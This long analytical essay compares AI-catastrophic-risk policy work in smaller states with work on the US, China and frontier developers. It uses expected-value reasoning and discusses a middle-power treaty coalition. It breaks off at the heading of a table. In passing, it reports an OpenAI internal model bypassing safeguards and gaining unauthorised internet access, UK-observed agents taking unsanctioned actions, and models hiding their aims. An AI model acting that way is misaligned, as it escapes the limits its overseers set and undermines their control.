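# Whether to work on smaller countries' AI policy or on the United States, China and the frontier AI developers

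## The choice and how expected impact is compared

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of the debate about reducing it through policy concerns the United States, China and the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Other states, from Germany to Estonia, get less attention, and people who work on the risk disagree about whether that is a mistake. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the decisions of a few companies matter a great deal. They disagree about where one more person or dollar could do most to change those decisions, or to limit the damage if nobody can change them.

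Suppose a civil servant in The Hague works on digital policy for the Dutch government and wants to spend the next five years on this risk. She can stay and work on how the Netherlands and the European Union (EU) treat AI, move to a think tank in Washington, or join the safety team of a developer in San Francisco. A foundation with a few million dollars for AI policy has much the same options, but it can divide its budget among them, which she can hardly do with her career.

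### Where the models come from, and who has authority over the builders

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so "notable" covers more models than "frontier". The totals change as Epoch adds models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later tally for 2025, from South Korea's science ministry, with the same order but higher counts of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea.

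Frontier AI looks even more concentrated when measured by computing power ("compute") instead of by number of models. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. China has about 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also draws on Epoch's data but measures compute in electrical power. Despite China's smaller share, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent as of March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, so work on American developers alone would leave out companies that were close to the frontier.

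Governments have legal authority over the AI developers located in their countries, and the United States used that authority in June 2026. President Trump had just signed an executive order under which federal officials could vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier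 model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government later lifted it.

The United States has much less AI legislation than that episode might suggest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the states were legislating in its place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), one of its two authors announced a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand.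 Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders already contesting who will handle AI. The rules for most of the world's frontier developers are still undecided, which is a reason to work on US policy, but a great many other people know this, which is a reason to work elsewhere.

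Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government, which a Dutch official or a foreign foundation has few ways to influence. Every government other than those of the United States and China must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) put it in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The EU comes closest to an exception, because its AI Act sets separate requirements for general-purpose models sold in Europe. Some states also have leverage over the hardware. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, makes almost every leading AI chip.

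The power to change how frontier models are built sits mainly with the US and Chinese governments and a handful of firms. But a newcomer may well have a better chance of changing something in a smaller country, where a ministry might have three people working on AI while Washington has hundreds. Most of the disagreement about where to work comes from this possible tradeoff between influence and access.

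### Which countries count as middle powers

Much of the writing on this subject calls the remaining states "middle powers", but writers apply the term to different states. Schwab and colleagues note that international-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition. Scholars have classified states by material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how the states' own diplomats describe them.

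In one narrow usage, a middle power is a state with real regional or international influence that is not a superpower and does not belong to the G7 (a group of large, rich democracies) or BRICS (a group of large emerging economies). Examples include the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Norway. Schwab and colleagues instead define the term by a country's position in the AI economy. Their "AI middle power" hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say in how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They count a country as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose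 models there, though outside estimates put those models below the threshold.

The two definitions cover quite different groups. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues study include five G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom), along with Brazil, India and South Africa from BRICS. They also include Kenya and Nigeria, which a test of economic advancement would exclude and which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Canada is a middle power under this definition but not under the narrow one, while the Netherlands is one under both. Brookings focuses on a third group, chiefly Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose industrial strength is central to its argument.

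The claim that "middle powers have leverage over chips" is true of Taiwan but not of Nigeria. It is safer to use "smaller countries" for every state other than the United States and China, and to group them by the kind of influence they have over AI development.

| Group | Members | Main hold on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 states acting as a bloc | A large market and binding rules for general-purpose models |
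| United Kingdom | One state, outside the EU | A government institute that tests frontier models |
| Chip-supply states | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Companies that make AI chips, memory, materials or the machines for making chips |
| Other mid-sized states | Canada, Australia, Brazil and others; India by position, though not by size | Home markets, regional influence and seats in international bodies |
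| Small states | Norway, Singapore, Estonia and others | Little market weight; in some cases research money or diplomatic access |

The United Kingdom has its own row because its officials see the models first-hand. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. Google DeepMind is also based in London, although its parent company is American. The rows overlap. The Netherlands votes on EU law and is home to the maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so the civil servant in The Hague could work on either, though the two jobs would have little in common. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a coarser but still useful division between countries deep inside the frontier supply chain and countries that are mainly exposed to its effects.

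### The formula

Comparisons between these places usually come down to an expected value. For a single policy:

expected impact per unit of effort = (rise in the probability that a government adopts the policy) × (fall in global risk if it does)

In symbols, the expected impact is I = Δp × ΔR. To derive this, let R₀ be the risk of catastrophe without the policy and R₁ the risk with it. Without the civil servant's year of work, the policy has probability p₀ of adoption, and the expected risk is p₀R₁ + (1 − p₀)R₀. With her work, the probability becomes p₁, and the expected risk is p₁R₁ + (1 − p₁)R₀. Subtracting the second expected risk from the first gives (p₁ − p₀)(R₀ − R₁), which is Δp × ΔR. This assumes that she changes only the probability of adoption; if she also improves the policy, ΔR is larger. The "policy" can also be a company's decision to test its models differently, so the formula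 covers the job on the safety team too.

Both factors have to be counterfactual, meaning measured against what would have happened anyway. Suppose she spends a year on a Dutch rule that obliges developers to report serious incidents, and the rule passes. If it had a 60 percent chance of passing without her and 63 percent with her (invented figures), her Δp is only three percentage points. ΔR is smaller too, because California's law already attaches duties to "critical safety incidents" and the EU has its own regime, so developers would have filed many of the reports regardless. ΔR should include only the risk that the extra reports remove.

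They also have to be marginal, counting only what one more person adds. If ten officials had already raised the chance from zero to 60 percent, they added six points each on average, and an eleventh who adds three points contributes half that average. One more adviser can also add more than the average by tipping a close vote. Estimates for jobs also need to account for replacement. If she turns down the think tank, it hires someone else, so her contribution there is the difference between her work and that person's. Someone else will also do her job in The Hague if she does not. A foundation needs a similar correction, since other donors may pay for a good project if it does not.

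People who compare causes tend to speak of scale, tractability, neglectedness and personal fit, and all four have a place in the formula. Scale is ΔR. Tractability is the size of Δp for a given amount of work. Neglectedness is mainly a reason to expect a high Δp, because the first few people in an area usually find the easiest gains. Someone who has already estimated Δp directly and then awards a bonus for neglectedness has counted the same thing twice. (An area can also be empty because the work there is hopeless.)

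Personal fit raises or lowers Δp for a particular person, and it matters more than usual in this choice. The Dutch official has the language, the contacts and some standing with ministers at home, but most federal posts in the United States are closed to her. If she had joined Anthropic's safety team, she could have lost access to the models she was there to test, because the directive of June 2026 covered the company's foreign employees. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with a drop of 80 percent in the last year alone. The foundation is not limited in the same way. It can keep shifting money until the last dollar does about as much good in each place, so it may well do best by funding a mixture.

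An effective US federal law that binds OpenAI lowers risk. If a smaller country such as the Netherlands wants to lower risk by influencing frontier development, ΔR also depends on whether a developer changes its models because of the Dutch law or a larger government copies it. If the probability of either happening, q, is one in ten and the policy is otherwise identical, Δp has to be ten times as high in The Hague as in Washington for the expected impact to be equal. Much of the disagreement is about q, and much of the rest is about how large the difference in Δp is. ΔR can also be negative, for instance if a rule drives training to a place with weaker safeguards.

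### Lowering global risk and improving one country's outcome

ΔR in the formula is a change in risk to the world. Most of what governments write about AI has a different aim, but the two are easy to confuse because the same institutions, and often the same words, serve both. Schwab and colleagues observe that much of the domestic AI policy in their sample aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through access to compute, skills, local-language capability and industrial strategy, and that this is the more pressing concern for many governments. Brookings wants middle powers to keep enough capacity and bargaining power that dependence on American or Chinese AI does not turn into subordination. These are reasonable aims for a government, but a Dutch compute subsidy could achieve them in full without changing the chance of a global catastrophe.

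Sometimes an asset can serve either aim but not easily both at once. Winter-Levy advises some governments to seek a position in the chip supply chain so that Washington will hesitate to cut them off from the best models. A government that wanted to slow a dangerous training run could threaten to withhold the same supplies, but this would risk the access that the first strategy protects. Other policies serve both aims. Better defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pathogens protect the country that pays for them, and also protect its neighbours if they stop an outbreak from spreading. Published safety research is a public good, so when a small country funds it, most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

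The two aims lead to different readings of the June cut-off. For a government worried about its own access, it was a warning about dependence on the United States. Someone worried about global risk would care more that one letter from Washington took two frontier models offline the same day. That is evidence that influence in Washington is valuable, but weaker evidence that an outsider could gain any.

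Four positions on this choice are common. Some people would put extra effort into the United States, China and the frontier developers, because only they can directly change how the most dangerous systems are built. Others think smaller states can restrain frontier development from outside through their markets, chip companies and diplomats. Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that such attempts mostly fail and that the tractable work in these countries is on how they deploy AI built elsewhere. A fourth group sees small states mainly as places to try out policies that larger governments might copy, and as sources of funding for safety research that anyone can use.

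## The case for working on the United States, China and the frontier developers

The fullest argument for putting extra effort into the superpowers and the developers is in *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The guide argues that the US federal government's decisions about frontier AI will affect the rest of the world because it has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. Politicians cannot master every subject and often defer to agency experts and congressional staff, so even people in fairly junior jobs can make a big difference. 80,000 Hours also thinks that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with it, and much of that work happens inside government.

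The guide's cautionary example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022, and illegally made fentanyl drove the later increase. An AI law could go out of date in the same way. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The person who drafts the clause on updating that threshold, probably a little-known committee staffer, may matter as much as the person who first proposed the law.

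In the formula, jurisdiction is a reason to expect a large fall in risk (ΔR). The claims about junior staff and implementation are about a policy's chances (Δp), and the evidence for them is much weaker.

For some people, timing strengthens the case. *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2025 guide that 80,000 Hours also published, describes "policy windows", short periods in which a crisis or discovery makes large changes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and when COVID-19 arrived, governments turned to biosecurity specialists who had worked on pandemics for years. The guide argues that if an AI crisis unfolded quickly, few parts of the government apart from the White House could act within hours. Influence that starts in a smaller country takes longer to reach a larger one. If a Dutch rule took two years to pass and a larger government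 took three more to copy it, the larger government's rule would arrive after five years, too late for decisions made in the next four.

But becoming useful in Washington takes time. The same guide tells newcomers to build skills and contacts first, and notes that most White House staff arrive with years of experience and that a security clearance can take more than a year. It advises people who expect the key decisions within three to five years to move into AI-focused jobs sooner and to consider congressional offices, which often require only a bachelor's degree and may promote quickly. Short timelines are therefore a reason to work in Washington mainly for people who are already there or could be there soon. For the civil servant in The Hague, whose contacts are all in Dutch ministries, they could be a reason to stay.

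### The United States

The Executive Office of the President has only about 2,000 staff, but it steers an executive branch of around three million people. The Commerce Department is probably the agency with the most direct influence over frontier AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sets export controls on chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the United States and rival countries.

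Policy made by executive action is also easy to undo. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, Trump mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms in his first term, Biden expanded this into restrictions on whole categories of advanced chips, and Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. An official who helped write the Biden rules could have seen much of that work reversed and then part of it return within a few years.

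The administration's main step on the developers' safety was a White House accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its effect on risk will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and what happens after a bad report. These are questions of implementation, so someone who accepts the 80,000 Hours argument would see useful work here even though nobody can enforce the accord.

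Congress looks more promising than it did in the summer. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majorities will have new power over investigations, spending and nominees. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* judges that the election result and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Lawmakers were also negotiating to add three bills on chip exports to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. Incoming members Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote major state AI laws, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

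It is less clear whether the new majority will spend its time on catastrophic risk. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the anger at AI to data centres. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promises many subpoenas. A congressional staffer who knows the safety issues could direct some of this attention to them. 80,000 Hours recommends committee jobs over jobs in a single member's office for this purpose, because committee staff draft more of the legislation. It also thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which set the testing agencies' budgets.

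The states move faster than Congress, and the guide describes their jobs as less competitive. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has taken up its own AI bill, SB 315, and California already has SB 53. The obvious weakness of state work is that a federal law could override it. It can also hurt legislators' careers. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's law, lost a congressional primary in June after a network that favours light regulation spent $8 million against him.

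### China

China's civil service law reserves government posts for Chinese citizens, and they are also the natural candidates for safety jobs at companies such as Alibaba. Foreigners mostly have to work through universities, joint conferences and unofficial talks, or on the American side of official relations between the two countries. An older 80,000 Hours review of governance careers lists China among the governments where work may be valuable, but most of its practical advice is about the United States.

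Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore held a forum in Hong Kong just after Amodei and Altman renewed their calls for restraint on 30 November. Supporters of diplomacy by small states could fairly cite the Singaporean university's role. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article in Turkish, reports that prominent Chinese advisers there opposed a general slowdown but favoured cooperation on safety. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs an institute on AI development strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. A foreign researcher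 probably couldn't persuade this group to support a pause, but they might consider a workable scheme for reporting incidents.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls this arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

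Talks between the United States and China on AI have produced little so far. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The governments set the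 next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

None of these announced terms requires a developer in either country to change anything. The dialogue is still arguably worth working on, because the incident channel needs rules on what counts as a serious incident, who contacts whom and how much they may reveal. Few people know both the technology and the two bureaucracies well enough to write them. The American jobs are probably in the Treasury, which leads the dialogue, and the State Department, so the citizenship problem applies here too.

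### The frontier developers

A researcher at a frontier developer who finds a better way to detect that a model is hiding its aims can try to have it used on the next model without waiting for a legislature. If the company publishes the method, its competitors can use it too. Among governance roles at these companies, 80,000 Hours is most enthusiastic about leadership posts and board seats. It also sees value in policy teams, which can model threats, improve information security and bring in outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour.

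Two frontier developers paused or delayed major training work in late 2026, though no law required it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Anthropic put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. These moves are encouraging about Anthropic's priorities, but they also mean that one more safety hire would join a large and growing staff.

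Competition limits how far such decisions go. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He asked Congress to bar every developer from using its latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days. He also announced that Anthropic itself would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Whether or not he is right about the danger, Anthropic will do much less alone than it thinks the law should require of everyone. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer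 over testing do not lose out. People inside a developer can push it to be as cautious as competition allows, but changing what competition allows probably takes a government.

Outside evaluators test a company's models or inspect its practices without working for the company. In early 2023, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with both companies cooperating voluntarily. Pledges made in September 2026 went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, agreed in October to assess Anthropic and had findings in November,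 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

That is quick progress for a voluntary promise. But an evaluator who depends on the company's permission still has a reason to be tactful, and the company can end the arrangement. Amodei's proposals for federal law would make embedded evaluators compulsory and give them the same access as employees, according to UA.News. In 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of few jobs in auditing. The pledges and the accord should create more, though mostly for people with technical skills. A foundation may have an advantage over individuals here because it can pay for evaluators who take no money from the companies they inspect.

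### The costs that the advocates list

80,000 Hours warns that most federal jobs require US citizenship and living in or near Washington. Many think tanks hire foreigners, and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents, though these are harder to get.

Many of the jobs are also partisan. Even a past donation can tie someone to one party for many roles, and people whose party is out of power may have to wait years for a political appointment. White House staff must advance the administration's policies even when they disagree with them. Hours are long, job security is low and turnover is high, so people must repeatedly rebuild their relationships with colleagues and superiors. These problems lower Δp, because someone who burns out after two years, or whose party loses, does not get the five years of influence that the estimate assumed.

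The most serious drawback on the list is accidental harm, which 80,000 Hours thinks is more likely on this path than on most other governance paths. An official might tie AI safety to one political camp, give the public the impression that the risks are under control, or suppress a very beneficial technology. A bad law is also harder to undo than a bad think-tank report. The central argument implies this danger, because if American policy matters more than any other country's, American mistakes do too. A misconceived Estonian rule, for example, would usually do much less damage to the world. The guide advises people to rule out actions with a large possible downside where they can, and to match their projects to their experience. It also warns that they may never find out whether a policy they helped to pass did any good.

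Jobs at developers carry a different risk. Commercial incentives push the companies to build more powerful systems, and 80,000 Hours says that people with strong ties to them may find it hard to conclude that development should slow down, or to advocate a slowdown.

### Washington's hostility to binding rules

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He has two years left in office and keeps his veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that observers do not expect sweeping federal regulation soon and think Democrats will begin with investigations. Δp therefore looks low for a binding federal safety law before 2029, and a person who moves to Washington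 only to pursue one is unlikely to succeed.

Defenders of the case can reply that the US government does much besides passing safety laws. The same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June and tightened chip controls in November, so it will act when it sees a threat to national security. Provisions can also pass as part of a defence bill that the president needs, as the export proposals might. Stopping bad policy is valuable too. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) reports that federal employees said they had more often done good by preventing unintentionally harmful policies than by causing remarkably good things to happen. A hostile administration may offer more chances to prevent such policies. Drafting a law now could also help, because it would be ready when a crisis comes or when a new president takes office in January 2029.

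These replies work well for export controls, oversight, testing agencies and state law, but they fit less well with the argument from urgency. If the decisive period is the next three to five years, two years of likely vetoes use up much of it, and preparing for 2029 is a gamble that the period will last closer to five years than three. Someone with a longer horizon can treat the present hostility as temporary.

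### Authority and the extra person

The other objection is that even if Washington has authority over the developers, one more person may not be able to do much with it. The evidence on this is thin. 80,000 Hours spoke to mid-level and senior federal employees, and most could name a time when they had made a large positive difference, for example by starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars. It could not check their stories. People who stay long enough to become senior are also likely to think that their work mattered, and the sample did not include those who left in frustration.

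The same guide estimates officials' influence by dividing the federal discretionary budget, which it puts at $1.2 trillion, among them. Split among about 12,000 senior executives and political appointees, that comes to $100 million each. (The guide prints $142 million, which would require a budget of about $1.7 trillion.) It warns that the method counts the same money several times and greatly overstates the influence of junior staff. An average share of the budget is also a poor measure of what changes when one official replaces another. In the guide's simple model, an average Washington employee spends 6 percent of a career in the senior executive service, which is less than two and a half years out of forty. Those years tend to come late, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to have influence soon.

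The best reply is that influence in this field does not depend much on rank. Elected officials are generalists, and when few of their advisers understand frontier models, even a 27-year-old who does may shape a bill. It is uncertain how true this still is, because the 80,000 Hours guide's claim about a shortage of AI expertise dates from 2019 and was last revised in 2023, well before AI became an election issue. The guide acknowledges "a significant chance" that the career leads to little social impact, and recommends it as a high-risk, high-reward choice.

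That may be enough, because a large ΔR makes up for a small Δp. If a Dutch policy has a one in ten chance of affecting frontier development, as assumed earlier, work in Washington breaks even when it raises a policy's chances by a tenth as much as work in The Hague would. An American who could get a committee job could plausibly have that much effect, but a Dutch official might not if she would spend three years at a think tank building the kind of contacts she already has at home.

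## The case for using smaller states to restrain frontier development

The civil servant who stays in The Hague can still try to change how developers build frontier models. Some people who work on catastrophic risk think that a government with no authority over a developer can still restrain it, by controlling something the developer needs or by pressuring the government that does have authority. They think q, the formula's term for the chance that a smaller country's policy affects frontier development, is higher than it looks or that states could raise it by acting together. Their proposals range from friendly advice in bilateral meetings to a treaty bloc that would threaten the United States and China with economic isolation.

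### Five routes

In 2024 an official working on AI for a middle power's government grouped the ways smaller states might restrain frontier development into five routes. One is to control inputs. States in the chip supply chain could use export restrictions to influence who gets the hardware for training frontier models, though the official wondered whether they will keep enough independent control of their industries to do so. Talent and data are also inputs, but it is harder to see how a state would withhold them.

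Funding research does not put pressure on anyone. Catching up in mainstream safety research would be expensive, so the official suggested funding public goods that no large government or developer was providing, such as incident data, outside monitoring of developers and better forecasts. However, extra money may achieve little if the shortage is of researchers.

Multilateral bodies give smaller states a vote or at least a seat. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has helped to set standards and definitions for AI. But dozens of governments may agree on a text that is too ambitious for the United States or China to accept. In bilateral relations, a smaller state can encourage either country to be more cautious when consulted, or host talks between them on neutral ground. It can also regulate, making safety a condition of selling in its market. The conditions must be light enough that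 developers comply rather than leave, but strict enough to lower risk. Other governments may copy a rule that works.

The official based this list on work experience and "armchair reasoning", and admitted a possible bias towards thinking that middle powers matter. The official thought that people who can already influence such a government might do well to use their position, but found it unclear whether newcomers should choose this work over their other options. This is more encouraging for the civil servant in The Hague than for the foundation, which has no such position.

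The routes also differ in how likely they are to provoke retaliation. Norway could host talks or fund a forecasting project without angering anyone, but this would restrain a developer only if the developer or its government already had some interest in restraint. Withholding chips or closing a market could work against an unwilling superpower, so a state that tries it alone should expect retaliation. The most ambitious proposal is for states to form a coalition to solve this problem.

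### The Vassal's Wager

Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that most people who call for an international ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) have never publicly explained how such a ban would come about. He names one exception, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It proposes a treaty among middle powers to prevent any country from building superintelligence, and it does not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

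The proposal builds on an earlier paper about what happens if states fail to coordinate. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that if AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest. The leader's advantage would then only grow, until the leader could overpower every other state. In this model, the superpowers race for that advantage until one wins and dominates the world permanently, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees it is about to lose attacks the leader and starts a major war.

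Middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to use its weapons, but the threat would not be very credible, because it would be unclear what would trigger their use and the country would have no smaller penalty to impose first.

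The remaining option is to side with one superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. If each of these had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about a quarter of the time.

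The argument depends on the assumption that a lead keeps growing. Stanford HAI found only a small gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, which shows no sign of a runaway leader so far, though *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes its claim about a later stage. The paper gives no detailed forecast for a world in which progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. Even people who expect superintelligence can draw the opposite conclusion from the weakness of middle powers. Forethought, for instance, has published advice that middle powers should help the United States and bargain hard while it still needs them to beat China.

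### How the coalition would work

Governments would first sign a treaty that takes effect only when its signatories represent at least 20 percent of world GDP and at least 20 percent of world population. Until then, each signatory can show the others that it is willing to act, without having to provoke a superpower or bear the full burden while the group is too weak to achieve anything.

Once the treaty is active, members impose export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent, because it bans trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. A non-member can avoid escalation by accepting a verification system that uses inspectors and other checks to confirm that nobody is developing dangerous AI.

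If a country continues dangerous research outside that system, members impose penalties that rise with the danger, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty sets the red lines and the response to each in advance, which makes the threat predictable. All members respond together, which spreads any retaliation across the group.

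In extreme cases, the coalition would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", so many governments would probably reject the claim. Leicht describes this part of the plan as threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. It is also the part most likely to make ΔR negative, because a coalition that attacked an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of war it meant to prevent.

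The two organisations expect the coalition to rely more on economic pressure than on force. As it grows, staying outside does a country more economic harm, and at some point each superpower could seriously damage the other by joining. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo from most of its trading partners while its main rival avoided one. This can work even if neither government fears extinction, as long as each fears being left outside after the other joins.

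Whether penalties are enough depends on how much a superpower expects to gain by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium comes to serve each superpower's own interest once it regards loss of control as costly enough. The paper is a preprint, but a much cruder sum of the same kind shows what a coalition could add. Let B be the value that a government puts on winning, L the harm it expects from losing control, r the chance of losing control and P the cost of the coalition's penalties. Compared with a halt by everyone, racing looks worthwhile when

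(1 − r)B > rL + P

If r is 10 percent, B is 100 and L is 500 (invented figures again), racing is worth 90 − 50 = 40 before penalties, so the coalition has to impose penalties above 40. If the government's leaders come to put the harm from losing control at 800, penalties above 10 are enough, and if they put it above 900, no penalties are needed. Persuasion can therefore replace some of the coercion. This calculation assumes that the rival would halt too. A government that expects its rival to cheat has much more reason to race, so the proposal depends on verification.

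The penalties could be substantial. Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies 67 critical goods for which the United States gets more than 80 percent of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. They include insulin, medical technology and specialised machinery. Because these are shares of imports, they may overstate the exposure of a country that makes most of its own supply. A European government seems very unlikely to withhold insulin from American patients to stop a training run, but it might withhold machinery.

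### Who would have to sign

In October 2025, the IMF projected a world economy of $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so the GDP threshold is about $24.7 trillion. World population is about 8.3 billion, so the population threshold is about 1.66 billion.

An obvious founding group would be the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. The GDP figures below for the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada come from Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. The other GDP figures and all the population figures are rounded estimates.

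| Member | GDP in 2026 (trillion dollars) | Population (millions) |
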